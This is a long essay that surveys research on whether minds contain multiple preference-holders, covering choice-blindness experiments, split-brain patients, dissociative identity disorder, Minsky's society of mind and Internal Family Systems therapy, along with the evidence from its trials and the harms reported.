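The people in Elster's example were misled without a false record when their social security number led them to offer more for a keyboard. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who ran that experiment, also paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. They first asked some people whether they would do it for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50 cents, and then asked everyone how much they would need to be paid. People who had heard the lower figure asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had heard the higher one asked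 for about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, so their comparisons made sense even though the starting point was arbitrary.

Such effects vary widely. When Fudenberg, Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012, they found very weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods and none on what they would pay for lotteries.

The wording of a question can affect people's choices even when the stakes are high. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better odds of surviving five years, but 10 patients in 100 died during or soon after it. When the researchers described the results as numbers of survivors, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they described the same results as numbers of deaths. Nearly everyone presumably wanted to live under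 both descriptions, but they had not settled how much immediate risk to accept for a better chance later. A doctor can find out whether a patient has settled this by asking with both descriptions.

### Nothing to discover, or something to keep to

The experiments on confabulation show that people can invent reasons, but they do not establish that people have no preferences until somebody asks. Someone who can't explain why she likes a face may still like it. In the Singapore experiment, people still preferred the face they had originally chosen, minutes after defending the other one.

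The experiments also tend to use choices that matter little to the people making them. Strandberg and colleagues found that students were most likely to correct an answer when it was both extreme and confidently held. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. Some preferences also last much longer than any of these experiments. David Sears and Carolyn Funk, whose research Strandberg and colleagues cite, followed people for almost four decades and found that their party loyalties held steady.

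Loyalty to a party could itself depend on a story people tell about themselves. About half of the Swedish voters who ignored their false score said they did so because of their ideology or how they had voted before. This suggests that people may partly make their preferences by describing themselves in a certain way and then keeping to the description. *Depolarizing American voters* similarly proposes that choice blindness occurs because people look at what they seem to have answered and infer their reasons from it. The larger shifts among students who argued for their altered answers fit this too.

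The two readings lead to different advice about the woman with the feed. If there is nothing to discover, the assistant gains nothing by asking what she really wants, because any answer is as good as another. On the constructive reading, when she asks for the lock at nine, she may be deciding to become someone who doesn't scroll at night. Her request deserves more weight if she usually keeps to it, and less if she has described herself that way for years but has never stopped scrolling at night.

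The constructive reading also makes it important that the assistant remembers her requests correctly. If it wrongly tells her that she used to prefer an open feed and asks her why, she may think of a reason and begin to want that feed.

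## Split-brain patients and dissociative identity disorder

In the choice-blindness experiments, healthy people lost track of an answer they had given minutes earlier. Split-brain patients and people with dissociative identity disorder have much larger gaps in self-knowledge. After split-brain surgery, a person may be unable to name an object that she is using correctly with her left hand. People with dissociative identity disorder report that another identity takes control and that they remember nothing of it afterwards. If one human body ever contains several preference-holders, these patients are the most likely examples.

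### What happens when surgeons separate the hemispheres

Surgeons had treated Gazzaniga's epilepsy patients by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Most of these patients say they feel unchanged, and they behave normally around other people.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found ways to send information to only one half of the brain. Whatever a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, as does most of what she feels with her left hand. The right hemisphere also controls that hand, but it usually cannot speak. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a patient who closes his eyes and holds a comb in his left hand. He can't say what it is, but if someone asks him to use it, he combs his hair.

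In another test, experimenters flash the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. According to *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), the patient says he saw "dog" but draws a fire with his left hand, and he never reports a hot dog.

In 1982, Donald and Valerie MacKay had one patient play a guessing game with himself. They flashed a digit on his left, and he guessed aloud what it was. After each wrong guess, his left hand pointed up or down to indicate a higher or lower number, until he got it right. It looked as if someone who knew the answer was helping someone who didn't, but he may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, and the pointing may only have helped him find the word.

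### Divided perception and unified responses

If each hemisphere had its own mind, a split-brain patient's answers should depend on whether he gives them with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients and found that the method of response mattered surprisingly little. With any of the three, the patients could report that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in their field of view. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on his left and named them better when on his right, regardless of how he responded. But the patients could not compare a picture on one side with a picture on the other.

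Pinto and colleagues concluded that split-brain surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious person. The patient would be like someone watching a film with the sound out of sync, who sees and hears everything but can't fit the sights and sounds together.

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga objected that two separate minds could produce the same results by cooperating. Each hemisphere has some control over the upper arm on its own side, so a correct response with the "wrong" hand need not mean that information has crossed between the hemispheres. Patients have also had years to learn to cue themselves. A slight eye movement towards a flash could reveal its position to the other hemisphere. Such cues work well when there are only a few possible answers, but they cannot easily convey which of many objects was in a picture. This fits the finding that patients do well at locating things and badly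 at comparing pictures.

In 2020, researchers from both camps jointly reviewed the evidence and agreed that it could not settle whether split-brain patients have one conscious mind or two. They suggested asking a patient to choose freely among four options and imagine the activity assigned to the chosen one, while a brain scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers would agree about a quarter of the time, and the chance of their agreeing ten times in a row is less than one in a million, so consistent agreement would count strongly against independent choice. But disagreement would not show that the hemispheres want different things, since two people with identical tastes can also pick different numbers when asked for one at random.

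The brain may need only a small part of the corpus callosum to share information between its hemispheres. Surgeons intended to cut the whole corpus callosum of a recent patient, BT, but stopped about a centimetre short to protect an artery. Bekir and colleagues compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. They expected BT to pass only the visual tests, because the remaining fibres at the back of the bundle normally carry visual information, but he also passed the tests of touch, language and spatial skill. The other patients showed the usual disconnection.

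Brain scans of the new patients gave a matching result. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports that these few fibres were enough to keep the two hemispheres working together. In a conference abstract, Volz describes severe disruption of the networks linking the hemispheres after a complete cut. Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, thinks BT's brain rerouted signals through the surviving fibres in the years after the operation.

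BT was also younger at surgery than two of the other patients, and he had about six years to recover before testing, while they had between six months and three years. Recovery time alone probably does not explain the difference, since earlier patients still showed disconnection many years after a complete cut. But BT is only one patient, and synchronised activity in his brain does not prove that he has a single consciousness.

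### Nagel's argument about counting minds

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that there may be no answer to the question of how many minds a split-brain patient has. If only the left hemisphere has a mind, then nobody is aware of a comb in the patient's left hand, even though the hand uses it intelligently, which we would normally take as a sign of awareness. If there are two minds, it is hard to explain why the patient walks, talks and gets dressed like one person.

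Nagel rejected the view that split-brain patients have one mind with divided contents, because a single person would then see both "hot" and "dog" and be unable to put them together, and he thought we could not imagine what that would be like. He also rejected the idea that a second mind appears only during the experiments, because flashing a word on a screen doesn't change the brain enough to create one. He concluded that these patients have no whole number of minds, by which he meant that our usual way of counting minds doesn't work for them, not that they have one and a half.

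Nagel's argument against the view that split-brain patients have one divided mind is the easiest to resist. When healthy people follow moving objects on both sides of a screen, each hemisphere independently tracks the objects on the opposite side, yet people seem to see all of the objects at once. So one person may be conscious of things that her brain has not combined. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues instead that a split-brain patient has two minds but is still one person, partly because neither mind recognises itself as distinct from the other.

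If Nagel is right, no one can count the selves in these patients, so a majority vote among them is impossible. A doctor can still ask a patient what he wants for lunch, and she has a problem only if he gives two different answers.

### Evidence of conflicting wants

Most of the experiments concern what patients know, and two people can know different things but want the same things. The evidence of conflicting wants is much weaker. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who choose what to wear and then find one hand reaching for other clothes. But these patients regard the hand as an annoyance and don't report a second personality. Such conflicts seem to occur mainly soon after surgery. The reaching may be purposeful, or it may be a reaction to whatever clothes are nearest.

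The best evidence comes from a teenager known as P.S., whose right hemisphere could understand questions and spell out answers. In 1977, Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Gazzaniga reported asking him what job he would like. He said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman. When they sent the question to his right hemisphere, his left hand arranged letter tiles to spell "automobile race". His left hand also spelled his first name, so both hemispheres apparently identified as Paul.

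P.S.'s two hemispheres did give different answers about the same life. But many teenagers want to be racing drivers and also have a more sensible plan, and they may mention either one depending on how they are asked. To show that P.S. had two preference-holders, the experimenters would have needed to find that each hemisphere kept to its own ambition and tried to advance it. The case would be much stronger if, for example, his left hand had taken steps towards a racing career.

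### Dissociative identity disorder

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, experience themselves as having two or more distinct identities that repeatedly take control. Roepke, Priebe and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder*, note that the description of the disorder in the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, includes sudden, temporary changes in attitudes and in preferences, such as those for food and clothes. DSM-5 also requires gaps in memory for a diagnosis, whereas the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, treats them as typical but not essential.

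Clinicians diagnose dissociative identity disorder mainly from what patients tell them, and need not see a change of identity themselves. One meta-analysis put its prevalence at 1.3% of the general population, which would be more than a million people in Germany. But Roepke and colleagues found that in 2023 it was the main diagnosis in only 381 cases (0.045%) in German psychiatric and psychosomatic departments. Either clinicians miss nearly everyone who has the disorder, or the surveys count many people who don't have it.

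Researchers also disagree about what causes dissociative identity disorder. According to the trauma model, a child who depends on an abusive adult copes by keeping the abuse separate from the rest of her life, and the separated memories and reactions develop into identities. Studies find an association between trauma and dissociation, but nobody has followed children over time to see the disorder develop. Patients typically say it began between five and eight, yet the German figures for 2023 include no patient under 15 with the disorder as the main diagnosis.

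According to the sociocognitive model, distressed and suggestible people learn to interpret their mood swings and confusion as the work of separate identities. They may learn this from films, websites or therapists. Bachrach and Huntjens (2025), in *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, stress that the model does not imply that patients invent their suffering. Its supporters point to an association between suggestibility and dissociative symptoms, but this does not prove a cause any more than the association with trauma does. Newer versions of both models allow for several causes, and many patients may have been abused as children and later learned to describe the effects in terms of identities.

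The disagreement affects how a clinician should ask about preferences. Asking each identity what it wants may reveal needs the patient cannot otherwise express, if the trauma model is right. But if the sociocognitive model is right, the same questions may help create the identities, just as students' altered opinions shifted further when the students had to argue for them.

Professionals remain divided over the diagnosis of dissociative identity disorder. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs*, a 2025 survey, includes 57 trauma therapists who use EMDR, a treatment in which patients recall distressing events while moving their eyes. Twenty-five of them would keep the disorder in the American diagnostic manual without reservations. Roepke and colleagues consider the diagnosis insufficiently validated and would use it only after ruling out other explanations.

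### Testing whether one identity remembers what another learned

A patient may say that one identity knows nothing of what another has done. To test this, researchers teach something to one identity, ask the patient to switch, and then test the other identity's memory. They compare the patient's results with those of people pretending to have the disorder, since anyone can claim not to remember.

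Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, used a test that is hard to fake. They recruited eleven patients and analysed results from nine. One identity answered questions about its life, including its favourite food and hobby. Two weeks later, another identity, which reported not knowing these answers, memorised three unrelated words. It then had to press "yes" for those words and "no" for all others, as fast as possible. Some of the others were the first identity's answers. People should take longer to reject an answer they recognise, because recognition pulls them towards "yes".

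The patients took 461 milliseconds to reject irrelevant words, 487 to reject the other identity's answers, and 491 for the tested identity's own answers. Huntjens and colleagues concluded that the information had passed between identities. But the delay for the tested identity's own answers, which the patients certainly knew, was not statistically significant, so the test may not have been very sensitive in such a small group. Actors trying to hide their knowledge also slowed down by 26 milliseconds on the other identity's answers, the same delay as the patients. The result is evidence against complete amnesia, but it doesn't show whether the patients were sincere.

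In *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021) compared patients with actors. They recruited 19 patients, of whom 12 successfully completed the first experiment and 14 the second. In the first experiment, one identity heard a story about an ordinary event, such as feeding ducks in a park, and another heard a different story. The first identity then tried to recognise sentences from both. In the second experiment, each identity did practical tasks, such as tracing a dog or folding paper. The table shows how many of the true sentences people recognised.

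| | Patients | Actors feigning amnesia | People given only the first set | People given both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story heard by the tested identity | 67% | 83% | 86% | 84% |
| Story heard by the other identity | 35% | 1% | 2% | 88% |
| Tasks done by the tested identity | 79% | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Tasks done by the other identity | 38% | 3% | 10% | 95% |

For the comparison groups, the rows refer to the first and second sets of material. The patients rarely said yes to false sentences, so they were not guessing. They recognised far more of the other identity's experiences than the actors admitted to, which suggests they were not simply pretending. But they recognised much less than people who had heard both stories. Marsh and colleagues suggest that patients believe they cannot reach another identity's memories and therefore don't search for them.

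Patients varied widely around these averages. Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues reported in *Correction* (2026) that the standard deviation for the 35% figure was 36 percentage points, not 18. Some patients must have recognised much more than others, and some may have recognised almost nothing. A belief about memory could explain both extremes, but so could a real barrier in a few patients.

*Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved* (2024) describes a study of 14 patients, 16 people simulating the disorder and 16 healthy controls. The patients were in an identity that avoided their traumatic memories. They reacted to another identity's trauma-related words as quickly as to their own, while scans showed more activity in frontal and parietal regions. The researchers interpreted this activity as control over unwanted knowledge and proposed replacing the term "inter-identity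 amnesia" with "inter-identity avoidance". The scans alone cannot show that patients were avoiding anything, because those regions are active in many demanding tasks.

Meta-analysis has not settled the dispute over amnesia between identities in dissociative identity disorder. Beker, Dorahy and colleagues published a meta-analysis in 2024, and McNally and Huntjens responded with a corrected analysis in *Does meta-analytic evidence support inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder?* (2025). Roepke and colleagues conclude that most experiments have not confirmed this amnesia.

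Shared memory does not imply shared preferences. Patients in the study by Huntjens and colleagues rated the tested identity's own answers 7.6 out of 9 for personal relevance and the other identity's answers 3.7. A patient may therefore recognise another identity's favourite food without accepting it as her own favourite. The study did not test whether patients would choose different foods in the two states when offered real meals. Such an experiment would tell us more about who holds the preferences than another memory test would.

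### Consent, responsibility and integration

Suppose a patient agrees on Monday to therapy that involves describing her childhood abuse. On Thursday, in a different identity, she refuses and says she doesn't remember agreeing. A doctor normally needs an adult's consent if she can understand and weigh the decision at the time. If the patient can do this on Thursday, her refusal is enough to stop that day's session. But the doctor can tell her what she said on Monday and why, and the memory experiments suggest that some of it may be familiar. If she keeps agreeing in one identity and refusing in the other for several weeks, she and the doctor could begin with something acceptable in both states, such as treatment for her nightmares.

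Courts have disagreed about whether people are responsible for crimes they say another identity committed. In 1982, an Ohio appeals court upheld Robin Grimsley's conviction for drunk driving, although she said that another identity had been at the wheel. The court held that only one person had driven the car, and that she was responsible because she had been conscious and acting voluntarily, whichever identity was in control. In 1993, a federal appeals court ruled that a jury should consider an insanity defence for Bridget Denny-Shaffer, who had abducted a baby, because there was evidence that her main identity had been neither in control nor aware of the crime.

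The legal scholar Elyn Saks argues that courts should usually excuse defendants with dissociative identity disorder unless all their identities knew about the crime and went along with it. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Steve Matthews see only one person in these cases, but they think the disorder may excuse a defendant if it prevents her from controlling what she does in another state. Their view spares courts from having to count persons. It also emphasizes control, which matters more than memory, since a driver who was too drunk to remember a crash is still responsible for it.

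In its 2011 guidelines, the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation tells therapists to treat a patient with dissociative identity disorder as one person and to hold that person responsible for what any identity does. Treatment traditionally ends with integration, in which the identities merge. If each identity is a separate person, this could amount to ending somebody's life. The philosopher Tim Bayne pointed out in 2002 that many ethicists face this conclusion, because they believe certain psychological abilities are enough for full moral status, and some accounts of the disorder attribute those abilities to each identity.

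The memory experiments make the conclusion less plausible. If an identity's memories are already available to the patient, integration may consist largely of her accepting them as her own. An identity's ambition to paint, for example, could still be lost if therapy persuades her that it was only a symptom. A therapist can guard against this by asking the patient which of the identity's projects she wants to keep.

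Some people who live as several selves do not want to merge them. They may regard themselves as a household that needs to cooperate, and some do not consider themselves ill. In 2017, Gergő Ribáry and colleagues interviewed six such people found online. The interviewees described selves with their own patterns of behaviour, but varied in how much memory the selves shared and how well they could control switching. Interviews with six volunteers can't establish what most people in this position want. Eve, Heyes and Parry reviewed the existing research in *Conceptualizing multiplicity spectrum experiences* (2023) and observed that little is known about such lives.

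Clinicians have moved some way towards this position. Bachrach and Huntjens say that integration is not always desirable or feasible, and that a stable inner world may be a better aim. They also describe schema therapy, in which the therapist takes the patient's experience seriously but explains her identities as stronger forms of states that everyone has. In a case series with no control group, six of eight patients no longer met the criteria for the disorder at follow-up. Roepke and colleagues advise therapists to acknowledge what patients experience without encouraging them to develop their identities further. That advice is sensible while no treatment has good evidence, though a patient who has lived as several selves for decades may feel that her therapist is not being neutral.

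### From rare patients to ordinary minds

Split-brain cases don't show that everyone has two minds, because the surgery could have created the division rather than revealed it. BT also passed the tests with only a small fraction of the usual connection between his hemispheres, so the hemispheres of an uninjured brain are unlikely to be cut off from each other.

Dissociative identity disorder shows that people can experience their own memories and wishes as somebody else's. This is a reason to doubt that having one body guarantees a unified mind, but it does not imply that a person who feels torn about a job has hidden identities. Like split-brain cases, the disorder is a poor guide to how ordinary minds are built, so therapists who speak of "parts" in ordinary people need evidence from people without the disorder.

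## Subagent models of the mind and Internal Family Systems therapy

A mind can have parts that are nothing like people. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky explained how a child could build a tower of blocks using only simple processes, which he called agents. An agent named Builder switches on others that choose a spot, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks switches on others that find a block, grasp it and put it down. Together these agents can build a tower, though none of them has a concept of one.

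Minsky's agents also compete. Wrecker, which knocks towers down, belongs to the same larger agent for play as Builder. Minsky proposed that the longer two agents conflict, the weaker the agent above them becomes, so a child whose Builder and Wrecker stay in conflict soon wanders off to eat. He also recalled getting sleepy over a problem and imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. Anger kept him awake, though the problem would never have interested Challenger. Minsky suggested that his agent for work could not switch off sleep directly but could do so by arousing anger, without needing any beliefs about Challenger.

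### Exiles, managers and firefighters

The parts in Internal Family Systems therapy (IFS) are much more like people. Richard Schwartz, an American family therapist, began developing IFS in the 1980s. According to *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet’s New Favorite Therapy* (McAllen, 2025), he had been trying to cure young people of bulimia by changing how their families behaved, but it wasn't working. When he asked them why, they said that an inner critic attacked them whenever something went wrong, which left another part feeling worthless, and that the binge rescued them from that feeling. Schwartz at first thought he had found an outbreak of multiple personality disorder, but then he noticed that he had parts too.

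IFS therapists look for three kinds of part. Exiles hold painful memories that the person could not cope with at the time. Managers arrange the person's life so that nothing stirs these memories up. Firefighters act when a memory has surfaced anyway, and do whatever dulls the pain fastest. Therapists also describe a Self, separate from the parts, as a calm, curious and compassionate core that everyone has, whatever they have been through.

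Suppose an accountant works until ten most nights, then drinks a bottle of wine and wakes up ashamed. When he was nine, his father read his school report aloud at dinner and called him lazy. On the IFS account, the exile is a nine-year-old who still believes he is lazy. A manager makes the accountant recheck his figures so that nobody can call him lazy again. At ten o'clock there is nothing left to check, the old feeling returns, and a firefighter reaches for the wine. In the morning another manager calls him pathetic, which hurts the exile again, so that night he works even later. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a deadlock between control and impulse as a core conflict in addiction.

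A therapist might first ask him to notice the urge to drink, where he feels it in his body and what it looks like if he pictures it. She then asks how he feels towards it. If he says he despises it, she takes this as a sign that another part is speaking, probably the morning critic, and asks that part to step back. They repeat this until he is simply curious about the drinker. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, 2026) describes this process, called unblending, as the first of two phases.

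Next he asks the drinker what it fears would happen if it stopped, perhaps that he would lie awake feeling worthless. He thanks it, and asks the drinker and the overworker for permission to meet the part they protect. In the second phase, unburdening, he pictures the boy at the dinner table, listens to him, and enters the scene to say what no adult said at the time. He takes the boy somewhere safe, where the boy lets go of the belief that he is lazy. Finally he returns to the two protectors and asks what they would rather do now. The overworker might settle for checking the figures only once.

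The order matters because the drinking may be a response to something else. Sotala (2018), in *Tentatively considering emotional stories (IFS and “getting into Self”)*, gives the example of a part that drinks beer to keep a traumatised part numb, so the person may have to deal with each part separately. If the accountant's therapist only stopped him drinking, he would still feel worthless at ten o'clock.

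Schwartz holds that every part is trying to protect the person, and he titled one of his books *No Bad Parts*. This is a sensible assumption for a therapist, since a patient who expects to be scolded for drinking won't say much about it. It is harder to test as a claim about minds, because almost anything a person does prevents something unpleasant. Schwartz also describes patients with rheumatoid arthritis who asked the pain in their joints what it wanted and heard answers such as "We’re going to cripple you so you can’t keep doing this." He attributes these answers to parts that were using the pain. But rheumatoid arthritis is an autoimmune disease, and if people can hear a motive behind that, hearing one behind a habit is weak evidence that the habit has one.

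### Sotala's reconstruction

Schwartz insists that parts are neither imaginary nor metaphors. Kaj Sotala, who at first thought IFS was nonsense, tries to keep the therapy without treating parts as inner people. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, he designs a robot that must learn to avoid disasters in a world too dangerous for trial and error.

The robot has sensors for damage and low battery. When they register enough distress, it stores a record of the situation and what led up to it, and similar situations then set off an alarm. These records correspond to exiles. The robot also learns to predict what will set off an alarm and avoid it, as managers do. Other routines, which correspond to firefighters, shut the alarm off once it has started. All of these are learned reactions, and the records exist so that the robot never forgets a danger. Schwartz, by contrast, thinks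 parts split off to protect the rest of the mind from damage.

The reactions have no access to each other. They compete for a workspace, roughly corresponding to consciousness, that holds one item at a time, such as a fear or an intention. Each reaction votes for an item, and at every step an item's chance of entering the workspace equals its share of the votes. An intention must stay in the workspace for several steps before the robot acts on it.

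Suppose the accountant's mind works like this, and he acts on an option once it wins three steps in a row. At ten o'clock, "check the figures again" has 6 votes, "go to bed" has 2, and everything else together has 2. The chance of winning three given steps in a row is 0.6³, or 21.6%, for checking and 0.2³, or 0.8%, for going to bed. If the reaction behind the checking weakens to 1 vote, the chance for checking falls to 0.8% and the chance for going to bed rises to 6.4%, eight times what it was, although his wish to sleep is no stronger.

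A manager can also keep a painful memory out of the workspace by voting for anything else. The robot then loses interest in certain topics or keeps forgetting them. Another process writes the robot's life story, but it has access only to the robot's intentions and actions, so it concludes that the robot is forgetful. This process resembles the interpreter that Gazzaniga described in split-brain patients, which explained why a patient had chosen a picture of a shovel without having access to the snow scene that prompted the choice.

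Sotala found the Self hardest to accept, because he saw no reason why one process among many should be the true one. He now thinks it is the state of a mind in which no alarm has priority, which would explain why people reach it by asking one part after another to step back. He suspects that some people experience their parts as talking characters because they represent their own reactions with the abilities they use to understand other people. His own parts feel more like bodily sensations and "shards of desire", but he says the therapy still works for him. On his account, it works by keeping a memory in the workspace long enough for the rest of the mind to re-examine it. The accountant can then recognize that he is forty and that his father's opinion of his spelling no longer matters.

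Even the word "reaction" may suggest too much independence. Sotala allows elsewhere that parts may be sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. On that view, the accountant would have one mind that judges his life by his father's remark at ten o'clock and by his doctor's advice at breakfast.

### How such a mind holds together, and how it fails

Such a system can behave sensibly with nothing in charge. In *Sequence introduction*, Sotala argues that people change their behaviour when three conditions hold: the mind as a whole thinks the new behaviour is probably better, no powerful reaction blocks it, and the person has enough slack to consider it. The accountant may meet the first condition every night but not the second, and in the weeks before a tax deadline he doesn't meet the third either. Reactions with different aims can also come to support the same behaviour. The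 robot's manager, for example, learns to support cooking dinner because a robot that is busy cooking doesn't poke the hot stove out of curiosity.

The system fails when a person silences an alarm instead of dealing with the danger. Wine stops the accountant from feeling lazy, but he is still just as afraid of being lazy. Two alarms can also form a cycle in which his response to each sets off the other. Drinking quiets his shame, but the wasted evening makes him afraid of falling behind, so he goes back to his desk at midnight, where the figures remind him of his school report.

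Sotala presents this account as a way IFS could be true, and says it doesn't show that IFS is true. He designed the robot with IFS in mind, so its resemblance to the IFS model is unsurprising. His claims about managers are also hard to test, because if a manager can appear as boredom, distraction or forgetting, few kinds of behaviour could count as evidence against its presence.

### The trials

In 2013, Nancy Shadick, Schwartz and colleagues reported the first randomised trial of IFS. They assigned 39 patients with arthritis to nine months of IFS and 40 to a comparison group that received information about arthritis by post. At the end, overall pain had improved by about 15 points more in the IFS group on a 100-point scale. A year later, IFS patients still reported less joint pain and fewer depressive symptoms, but there was no lasting difference in anxiety or in disease activity, which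 doctors assessed without knowing who had received which treatment. Because the comparison group had no therapist, the trial can't show whether the benefits came from IFS itself or from nine months of company and attention.

The second trial compared IFS with cognitive behavioural or interpersonal therapy in 37 female students with depressive symptoms. McAllen reports that symptoms fell, with no significant difference between IFS and the other treatments. The study excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about severe depression.

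The most dramatic result comes from a 2022 pilot study by Hilary Hodgdon, Schwartz and colleagues. They offered IFS to 17 adults with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) who had suffered several kinds of childhood trauma. Thirteen completed the treatment, and a month later 92% no longer met the criteria for PTSD. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to enter treatment when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway.

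Researchers at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts then turned IFS into an online group programme called PARTS. In an early test with 15 people, PTSD symptoms fell by 0.7 standard deviations over 16 weeks. The 2025 pilot offered ten adults with both PTSD and a substance use disorder a version with 12 group sessions and six individual ones. Their PTSD scores, on a scale from 0 to 80, fell by 1.7 points a week, or about 20 points in all, and their craving fell by about 3 points on a 30-point scale. Only seven people finished, and the pilot also had no comparison group. The researchers did not test whether anyone was taking fewer drugs, and participants were only mildly clear about how the programme would help with their drug or alcohol use.

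The best evidence so far comes from Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*. They randomly assigned 60 patients with PTSD to the internal family systems treatment, called PARTS, or to a nature-based stress-reduction programme. Both offered 16 group sessions and eight individual ones. PTSD symptoms fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The PARTS patients attended more sessions and were more satisfied, which matters because many patients drop out of PTSD treatment.

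This suggests that much of the improvement in the earlier pilots came from things that any well-run group provides. It does not prove that the two programmes work equally well, because a trial of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a worthwhile advantage for PARTS of 0.4 standard deviations. According to the IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*, the Foundation for Self Leadership, the institute's non-profit partner, paid for the trial, though the researchers worked independently. The foundation also funded the 2025 pilot.

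Ally and colleagues studied how PARTS might work in a further 30 patients. Those whose self-compassion and ability to step back from their thoughts increased most tended to lose more of their PTSD symptoms (a correlation of −0.47 after allowing for changes in self-criticism and emotional control). The researchers took measurements only before and after the programme, so feeling better may have made people kinder to themselves, rather than the reverse. They also took their questionnaires from research on mindfulness, which teaches people to step back from their thoughts without giving those thoughts names or motives.

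### Reported harms

Many more therapists offer IFS than one would expect from this evidence. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, found 45,764 therapists who mentioned it on one American directory. They worry most about patients with psychosis, who were excluded from the studies and might be confused further by talk of separate inner beings. They also mention lawsuits in which former clients blamed IFS practitioners for false memories. The American Psychological Association told McAllen that it cannot make a recommendation about IFS without much more research. A more favorable 2025 review, cited in Wikipedia's *Internal Family Systems Model*, calls the method promising.

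The most serious reports concern Castlewood, an American treatment centre where Schwartz had trained staff. Pacific Standard's *The Most Dangerous Idea in Mental Health* describes a father who was planning to bring his daughter home when a director told him she was now accusing him of abuse. Psychotherapy Networker's *How the False Memory Debate Rewrote the Rules of Practice* describes another patient, whose recollections turned out to be unsupported by any evidence, and compares the affair to the recovered-memory therapies of the 1990s.

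After a magazine article revived the story in 2025, the IFS Institute replied in *Response to New York Magazine Article* that the alleged conduct was contrary to IFS, which does not accept recovered memories as fact without corroboration. It added that Schwartz had only been a consultant and trainer at the centre and that no lawsuit named him. *A clinical and methodological analysis of The Cut's flawed coverage*, a defence of IFS, accuses the magazine of confusing him with an unrelated man of the same surname who had helped to run the centre. These replies are fair to Schwartz but less reassuring about the method, because a patient who has pictured a scene in detail and comforted the child in it may believe it happened, whatever her therapist's policy is.

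Nobody knows how common such harm is. Ally and colleagues recorded no adverse events, but only 26 of their patients started the programme. If a harm affected one patient in twenty, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of those 26 would experience it.

A milder risk is that patients stop trusting their own judgement. DB Recovery Resources' *Internal Family Systems therapy* (2026) points to a Vox interview in which the journalist Sigal Samuel and the psychiatrist Carl Erik Fisher discuss how IFS might "epistemically harm" clients. McAllen experienced a mild version of this when she told Schwartz that she was sceptical, and he asked her to find the sceptical part in her body and ask what it was afraid of. That could be an interesting question, but the small number of trials is a reason for doubt regardless of her fears.

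### Other ways of talking to parts

IFS is one of several therapies that work this way. In two-chair work, which comes from Gestalt therapy, the accountant would sit in one chair and speak as his critic, then move to another and answer it. Leslie Greenberg and colleagues compared client-centred therapy for depression with the same therapy plus chair work and similar exercises. In a 1998 trial with 34 patients, both treatments had reduced depression about equally by the end. In a 2006 trial with 38 patients, those who also did the exercises improved more. These comparisons are more informative than one between IFS and leaflets, because both groups had a sympathetic therapist. But the researchers were testing a treatment they had developed, and they added several exercises at once.

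Schema therapy, which Jeffrey Young developed for personality disorders, has stronger support. Schema therapists speak of modes, such as a vulnerable child, a punitive parent, a detached protector and a healthy adult. In 2006, Josephine Giesen-Bloo and colleagues reported a trial of 86 patients with borderline personality disorder. After three years, 45% of those in schema therapy had recovered, compared with 24% in a form of psychoanalytic therapy.

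A schema therapist would regard the accountant's morning critic as his father's voice, which he absorbed as a child, and would help him silence it. An IFS therapist would thank the critic for trying to keep him out of trouble. If both approaches help, as they may, patients can benefit from a conversation with a part even when the therapist is wrong about what that part is. Schema therapy's healthy adult mode raises a puzzle like the one about the Self, and *Positive constructs in schema therapy* (2026) recommends that researchers clarify what this mode is.

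### Whether parts exist

Talking to parts may help people even if the mind has no parts. When IFS patients improve more than others, the reason might be the therapist's attention, a kinder attitude to themselves, or practice at facing a painful memory from a safe distance. Imagery rescripting, for example, closely resembles unburdening. The patient imagines an adult entering the remembered scene and protecting the child, without anyone needing to call the child a part. In a 2020 trial of 155 people with PTSD from childhood trauma, imagery rescripting and EMDR both produced large improvements.

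A better trial would give three groups the same number of hours with the same therapists. Therapists would tell one group that their parts are real, tell another that parts are a useful way of imagining things, and help the third face the same memories with the same compassion but without mentioning parts. If the first two groups did best, dividing the mind into parts would be worthwhile. Even then, the trial would not show that the parts existed before the therapist asked about them.

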